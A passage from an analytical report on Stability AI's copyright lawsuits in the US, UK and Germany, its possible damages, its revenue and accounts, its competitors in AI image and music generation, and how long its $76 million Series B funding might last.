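- how much of the original the defendant copied
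- the effect on the market for the original

Training uses whole pictures, many of them highly creative, so the second and third fair use factors don't favour Stability AI. The company needs to persuade the court that training serves a new purpose and that the resulting model does not unfairly damage the copyright owners' market.

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training went against the AI company. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup that has since closed. Ross had trained its search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, much of it from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Westlaw's editors write. The trial judge had rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025,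 mainly because Ross had used the material to build a rival to Westlaw.

Stability AI can point to several differences:

| | Ross | Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copied material | One company's legal summaries | Pictures from all over the web |
| What the system produces | A list of existing court decisions | New pictures |
| Competition with the owner | Direct rival in legal research | Strongest against Getty, harder to show for a single artist |

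The difference in what the systems produce probably matters most. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Lawyers still expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in AI lawsuits almost immediately. Generating new material may not help a defendant, because an image generator can make a picture that a customer uses instead of buying one, while a search tool sends its users to the original court decisions.

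Getty has the best chance of using the Ross decision. It sells stock pictures to the same kinds of customers who might use Stable Diffusion, and since 2023 it has sold its own image generator, developed with Nvidia and trained on licensed pictures. It can therefore claim harm to a rival product as well as to its photographs, much as Thomson Reuters did, and cite that product as evidence that developers can build an image generator from licensed material. The individual artists have a harder case because each would have to link lost income to one model among many, or rely on market dilution, the argument Universal and Sony are making against Suno.

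The court that decided the Ross case covers Delaware, where Getty first sued. If Getty had stayed there, the ruling would have bound the judge in its case. California is in a different circuit, so Getty can now only ask the California court to follow the ruling.

In June 2025, two judges in Northern California ruled, in lawsuits by authors against Anthropic and Meta, that training language models on books was fair use on the evidence before them. One added that in many cases it would not be, because AI-written books could flood the market for human ones. The fair use rulings should encourage Stability AI, but the artists and Getty have had plenty of time to collect the evidence of market harm that Meta's opponents lacked.

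### The Munich rulings on memorisation

In November 2025 a Munich court took a very different view, ruling that the weights of an OpenAI model contained song lyrics and that this was itself copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics, which ChatGPT could repeat. OpenAI said it would appeal.

GEMA then won against Suno in the same court. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a British journalists' union branch, describes the decision on six sample compositions. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the compositions for training in the United States, keeping them in the model, offering that model to the public and producing music that reproduced them. It applied American law to the training and ruled that it was not fair use, partly because Suno had bypassed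 YouTube's download restrictions.

The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of a recording and is still a copy of it. On this view, if someone can extract a work from the model, the model must contain it in some form. The comparison works well for a song that a model repeats almost note for note, but poorly for the vast majority of training examples, which nobody can recover.

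GEMA presented evidence to the Munich court that the models could reproduce particular works, while Getty accepted in the English case that Stable Diffusion stored none of its pictures. The Freelance therefore goes too far in concluding that the Munich court "directly contradicted" the English one. Popple and Acton point out that the English appeal won't settle the issue, which will have to wait for another case. Smith's ruling leaves room for that case, since a model that did contain a copy might well be an infringing copy under her test.

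There would be evidence against Stable Diffusion, but only for a small number of pictures. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, took the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared especially often in the training data and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images for each. They recovered about 100 near-copies. A court that followed the Munich ruling could hold Stability AI liable for those pictures, but the study would not prove that the model contained the billions of others it was trained on. The evidence would help a photographer whose picture appears all over the web much more than an illustrator with a small following.

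Open weights could worsen the company's position in Germany. If memorised works count as copies, anyone who downloads the weights there makes new copies that Stability AI cannot recall. But the two decisions come from a single lower court and don't bind courts in England or the United States, and no German court appears to have ruled on a Stability AI model.

### What could a loss cost?

Each side had spent over £7 million on the English case by December 2025, according to Hersey (2025), in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*. Getty had to pay almost £4.4 million of Stability AI's costs in advance. If Getty's appeal succeeds, the court could reverse that order. Stability AI might then have to return the £4.4 million and pay a similar share of Getty's costs, leaving it roughly £9 million worse off, excluding damages and the cost of the appeal.

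CMS expects that a win for Getty could lead to damages and a ban on distributing the model in the UK. The ban might not hurt Stability AI much, because the company could stop British downloads and keep serving customers from computers abroad, a workaround that Popple and Acton also mention. The company has already retired the versions with the watermark problem, but it still has to pay whatever damages a separate inquiry sets for those. The bigger effect would be on future business, because other rights holders could bring similar claims over any downloadable model trained without permission.

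The American cases could cost far more. US law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of the actual loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For Evox's 100,000 photographs, the calculation is:

| Award per photograph | Total |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $75 million |
| $30,000, the usual maximum | $3 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $15 billion |

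Even the lowest figure in the table is almost exactly what Stability AI raised in its Series B. The real risk is smaller than these figures, because Evox would have to win first and show that it had registered the photographs in time. The court might also treat a group of photographs as a single work, and Runway and DeviantArt could pay part of any damages. The internal chat of 2022 could be relevant to wilfulness, because it shows that staff expected trouble over copyright but also thought the training might be legal.

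Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors is a more realistic comparison. It paid $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At the same rate, Evox's pictures would come to $300 million, four times the funding round. But Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries, and a licence for a car photograph usually costs much less than one for a whole book. Stability AI also has far less money than Anthropic, so its opponents may prefer a smaller payment, a licensing deal or shares to a judgment it could never pay.

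Limited liability protects the eleven investors from the company's debts. Getty or Evox could not normally make Universal or Electronic Arts pay a judgment against Stability AI, and the investors can lose no more than they put in. In England, Getty's opponent is the British subsidiary, while the investors own shares in its American parent. That could make it harder for Getty to collect a large award, though the parent may well choose to pay to protect its business.

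The investors' shares could still lose all their value. Anyone who won a money judgment against Stability AI would be a creditor, and creditors are paid before shareholders, including those in the Series B. Investors in a company with open lawsuits often ask for written assurances about its legal risks, or for extra shares if a case goes badly. Stability AI and its backers have not disclosed any such terms. A promise of compensation from the company would be worth little if a lawsuit had already used up its money.

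## Can the company compete, and how far does the money go?

Stability AI appears to earn most of its revenue from image models, although its newest investors are mainly interested in music. Its latest known annual revenue is £43.9 million, for 2024. Several competitors have each raised three to seven times as much as the Series B in a single round. At the rate Stability AI was losing money in early 2024, $76 million would last less than eight months. It probably loses much less now, but it has not published a figure.

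### How does Stability AI earn money?

The company has four main sources of income:

- people who use StableAudio.com pay for subscriptions and credits
- developers pay for each picture or sound their software requests from Stability AI's servers through an API, a connection between two programs
- larger businesses pay for a licence to run the models on their own computers
- clients pay Stability AI's staff to adapt models for them

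The research firm Sacra lists API prices of 2 credits for a quick image enlargement, 60 for the most elaborate enlargement and 20 for a piece of audio. Stability AI has charged $10 for 1,000 credits, so a track costs 20 cents and the company must sell five million tracks to bring in $1 million. The large Stable Audio model makes its longest track in 1.8 seconds on a chip that rents for a few dollars an hour, which comes to a fraction of a cent per track if the chips stay busy. Sacra's warning that computing costs squeeze the company's profit on each request therefore hardly applies to music, where the company's problem is finding enough customers.

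According to Stability AI's *Select a license*, commercial use is free for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue, "regardless of the source of that revenue". A film studio that takes in $5 million a year therefore needs an Enterprise licence even if it earns nothing directly from the pictures it generates. Pure research is free for everyone. Enterprise prices are negotiable, and custom training and consulting cost extra.

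In its *License Update*, Stability AI asks commercial users to report themselves. It has little choice, because it can't see a model running on someone else's computer. Large businesses will often pay anyway because their lawyers insist, but a studio just over the limit could easily ignore the rule.

The customer list on Stability AI's home page is less informative than it looks. The seven logos include those of Universal and Warner, which are now shareholders, and those of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which offer Stability AI's models to their own customers.

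### What do free weights do to sales?

Free models can bring in paying customers. Sacra's *Stability AI's Open-Core B2B2C Model* describes a developer who downloads a model to test it, then pays for hosting as use grows, or for a licence when a legal department gets involved. Until then, Stability AI pays nothing for that developer's computing.

But most users never need to pay. Sacra estimates that Stable Diffusion powered roughly 80% of AI-generated images online in 2024, and that Stability AI's revenue that year was $50 million. It estimates that Midjourney, which keeps its weights private, has annual revenue of about $200 million. The 80% is a rough guess because nobody can count the pictures people make on their own computers, but Stability AI clearly earned far less than you would expect from its models' popularity. According to The Decoder, Mostaque has admitted that the company did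 not focus on revenue until late 2023.

Black Forest Labs has done better with a similar approach. Its founders include Rombach and Esser, who led the development of Stable Diffusion. Sacra's *Stability AI moves to usage-based monetization* notes that Black Forest Labs also combines open weights with API fees and annual licences. However, it keeps its best models private, and some of its open models require a paid licence for commercial use. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay it $140 million over two years. A company that releases open weights can therefore still earn substantial revenue if it also has better models to sell.

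Listeners did not clearly prefer Stable Audio's paid large model to its free medium one. A small studio therefore has little reason to pay for the large model, though it may pay for the convenience of the website.

### What do the accounts show?

The British company, Stability AI Ltd, filed its accounts for 2024 on 27 December 2025. These are the main figures from the company-data service Endole:

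| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover for the year | Not reported | £43.9 million |
| Cash | £3.3 million | £19.1 million |
| Total assets | £12.3 million | £23.5 million |
| Total liabilities | £55.9 million | £65.2 million |
| Assets minus liabilities | −£43.6 million | −£41.7 million |
| Employees | 45 | 59 |

Turnover of about $56 million for 2024 is surprisingly high. Revenue in the first quarter was reportedly under $5 million, so the other three quarters would have had to average at least $17 million. Sacra's estimates also show revenue rising sharply, from $8 million in 2023 to $50 million in 2024, and in December 2024 Akkaraju claimed triple-digit growth.

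Another possible explanation is that the turnover includes payments for research from the American parent, in which the investors hold their shares. The accounts cover the British company and its subsidiaries but not the parent, so such payments could count as turnover even though no customer had bought anything. The whole £43.9 million therefore can't be assumed to be sales.

In December 2024, Akkaraju said the company had "no debt, nothing", which is hard to reconcile with these liabilities. Three weeks later, the British company owed £65.2 million, or about $82 million. He may have meant that the company no longer had bank loans or overdue cloud bills. Much of the £65.2 million could be money that the parent raised from investors and lent to this British subsidiary. Advance payments from customers also count as liabilities.

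Endole does not list a profit or loss. The gap between assets and liabilities narrowed by £1.9 million, but forgiven debts and new capital would also narrow it, so the company did not necessarily make a profit of that size. The best available figure for losses is still The Information's report of more than $30 million in the first quarter of 2024.

The rise from 45 to 59 employees may also be misleading, because the 2024 accounts include subsidiaries and the earlier ones may not. Stability AI's Wikipedia article lists 170 employees in 2024. That roughly fits the layoffs that spring, when the company cut about 20 people, or a tenth of its staff.

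Stability AI filed its 2024 accounts almost three months after the 30 September 2025 deadline listed in Companies House's *Company Overview for STABILITY AI LTD (12295325)*. Its 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026. The company did not mention revenue, profit or the number of paying customers in its August announcement.

### How big are its rivals?

The funding figures below come mostly from the companies' own announcements. Some are at least a year old, and the companies may have raised more money since.

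| Company | Main products | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Images, music, 3D, client work | $76 million raised, announced August 2026; worth about $493 million on Forge's estimate |
| Suno | Complete songs | $250 million raised at a valuation of $2.45 billion, November 2025; revenue of $300 million a year, February 2026 |
| Udio | Songs, now moving to a closed remix service | $10 million raised, April 2024 |
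| ElevenLabs | Voices and music | $500 million raised at $11 billion, February 2026; revenue of over $330 million a year at the end of 2025 |
| Black Forest Labs | Images | $300 million raised at $3.25 billion, December 2025 |
| Runway | Video | $315 million raised at $5.3 billion, February 2026 |
| Midjourney | Images and video | Revenue of about $200 million a year and over 21 million users on the chat service Discord, undated estimates from Sacra |
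| Google | Music, images, video and general models | Parent company's revenue above $400 billion, 2025 |

Suno is the most important comparison for the record companies. It had more than two million paying subscribers in September 2026, Axios reported. Its revenue is several times Stability AI's, even if all of Stability AI's British turnover came from customers. ElevenLabs is a more direct threat to Stability AI's sales pitch, because it too has music licences, and it can generate singing.

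Google and OpenAI can include image generation in products people already use, and Google has done the same with music in its Gemini app. Sacra points out that companies of this size can run such services at a loss to win customers. Stability AI can't do that for long, which is a good reason to concentrate on professional users who need more control than a chatbot gives them.

Stability AI also has to compete for researchers, and losing a senior one matters more to it than it would to Google. Julian Parker (not the chairman, Sean Parker), who helped develop Stable Audio, left for Spotify in May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI’s Julian Parker, a key researcher behind Stable Audio*. He joined a team working on what Spotify calls "artist-first AI".

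Spotify plans to launch its own tool for fans to make AI covers and remixes in early 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Spotify has well over 250 million paying subscribers. If 1% of them paid $4.50 a month, the tool would bring in about $135 million a year before payments to musicians. If Warner and Stability AI are planning their own remix service, they will be competing with a company that already has a large audience.

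### Does a licensed tool have to be better?

When it announced the Series B, Stability AI argued that AI built around artists will only win if a licensed platform gives people a better experience than an unlicensed one. The Next Web reads this as a claim about product quality rather than ethics, and as a concession that unlicensed tools already work well enough for people to use them.

The history of online music supports the theory. Courts shut down the original Napster, but people moved to other free services, and legal streaming took off only once it was more convenient than piracy. Sean Parker, who was involved in both Napster and Spotify, now says that asking for forgiveness afterwards did not work out well the first time, according to 24matins.

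A licensed tool could win some customers even if it is slightly worse than its unlicensed rivals. An advertising agency or film studio may choose it for the legal protection, since one lawsuit could cost far more than the time a better tool would save. The makers of unlicensed tools could also lose in court, in which case some of their customers would switch to licensed tools even if those tools hadn't improved.

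A hobbyist making a birthday song has little reason to care about legal protection. Professional musicians have more reason to care because they release their work publicly, but many can't afford a lawyer. The free Community licence doesn't include legal protection, so most independent musicians would have to choose Stable Audio for its quality or on principle.

Stable Audio's plugin and editing tools give it some practical advantages for producers. Futurum Group's *Stability AI’s $76M Bet* argues that the plugin "targets the exact workflow" of professional producers. It names Ableton and Pro Tools as examples of software they already use, but the plugin's first version doesn't support Pro Tools.

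Stable Audio can't sing lyrics. Its researchers compared it only with open models and its own earlier versions, but most customers will be choosing between Stable Audio and a commercial service such as Suno or ElevenLabs.

The theory also assumes a clear distinction between licensed and unlicensed platforms, which is becoming less clear. Suno developed its v6 model with Warner, BMG and Believe, and Udio has settled with Universal and Warner. If all the leading tools become licensed, Stability AI will lose its simplest selling point and will have to offer a better product, as its theory says.

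### Who wants AI-made music?

People are making far more AI music than anyone listens to. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of listening. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, usually because someone had programmed computers to play them and collect royalties. If that proportion still held, real people playing AI tracks would account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of Deezer's streams.

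Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, which lowers their share of listening. Its figures also don't cover human recordings with, for example, an AI-generated drum part, which is the kind of music Stability AI hopes to support. The figures are strong evidence against a big audience for fully AI-generated music, but weak evidence about demand for professional tools.

Many of Suno's two million subscribers probably pay because they enjoy making songs, whether or not anyone else hears them. This market is large, but Stable Audio is poorly suited to it because it lacks vocals.

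Some professionals use AI for finished music. WBUR (2026) describes Christopher "Topher" Townsend, a Mississippi rapper who uses an AI voice for all the singing in his gospel music, which has topped Billboard charts. His success shows that listeners will sometimes accept an AI voice, but it depended on AI-generated vocals, a feature Stable Audio lacks.

In 2024, the sample library Tracklib surveyed more than 1,100 music producers, and about a quarter said they used AI. Of those AI users, nearly three quarters used it to separate a recording into its instruments, about a fifth used it to generate parts for their songs, and only around 3% used it to make whole songs. These figures suggest that about one producer in twenty was generating musical parts, which is the main use of Stable Audio. That share has probably grown, as the tools have improved a great deal since then. Tracklib's customers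 also like sampling human recordings, so they may be more sceptical of AI than other producers.

The industry remains divided on AI. In August 2026, Dr. Dre compared AI to the drum machine and said that only people who struggle to create are frightened of it, according to The Next Web. The following week, Australia's main charts excluded songs made mostly or entirely by AI. Such a rule could help Stability AI, since an otherwise human-made song that uses its tools for one part should still qualify.

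In September 2026, Akkaraju predicted that the company's tools would be essential to making all music within a year (Cheng, 2026, *Stability AI CEO*). This is very unlikely, because the plugin was then six weeks old and ran only on Macs, and plenty of musicians will go on recording without any generative model. A large number of paying professionals by September 2027 would be a more realistic sign of success.

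### Why are small models cheaper to train?

The cost of training depends mainly on the number of weights and the amount of training data. For a transformer, a common approximation is:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

A piece of training data is a fragment of a word in a language model, or one compressed frame of sound in Stable Audio. For each piece, training takes about two calculations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how the weight should change. A model with twice as many weights and twice as much data therefore takes four times as much computation to train.

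A general language model needs huge numbers of weights and huge amounts of training data because it has to handle everything from chemistry to contract law. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion pieces of text. Stable Audio's medium transformer has 1.4 billion weights. If we assume that its 1.28 million training files last two minutes on average and that training goes through them 100 times, then by the formula Llama would need about 27,000 times as much computation. This estimate leaves out Stable Audio's autoencoder and later training stages, but they would not come close to closing the gap.

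Mostaque said that the 150,000 chip-hours used to train Stable Diffusion would have cost about $600,000 at market prices. At that price, $76 million would pay for more than a hundred such training runs.

The finished model is only part of the cost, because researchers also run many experiments that never become products. Small models save money only if the company doesn't build too many of them. Stability AI was on course to spend $99 million on computing in 2023, even though its models were small compared with those of the largest laboratories. At the time, it was working on language, code, images, video and sound, and paying for a large cluster of chips.

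Low training costs also help competitors. A small research group can train an open music model and give it away, which makes it harder for Stability AI to charge much for its own.

### How long would $76 million last?

The answer depends on how quickly the company loses money:

months = money available ÷ (monthly spending − monthly revenue)

| Monthly shortfall | Time until $76 million runs out | Basis |
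|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7.6 months | Reported loss in the first quarter of 2024, before the rescue |
| $4 million | 19 months | Illustration |
| $2 million | 38 months | Illustration |

The first row is probably too pessimistic for today, because suppliers cancelled about $300 million in future obligations during the rescue. But if Stability AI still employs 170 people at an average cost of $200,000 a year, staff alone cost about $2.8 million a month. Revenue at the 2024 level would cover that and leave nearly $2 million a month for computing, offices and lawyers, but only if all the British turnover came from outside customers.

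The company may also have started spending the money long before it announced the round. If investors paid in September 2025, when Forge dates the share sale, a shortfall of $4 million a month would have used up about $57 million by early December 2026, leaving $19 million, enough for less than five months. If they paid in August 2026, about $62 million would be left at the same rate. Stability AI may also have cash from earlier rounds, so neither figure is an estimate of its bank balance.

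If the money ran out, Stability AI would have to sell more shares or find a buyer. It explored a sale in late 2023, according to *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023). A buyer today would get a music model trained on licensed data, but would also have to deal with the lawsuits over Stable Diffusion.
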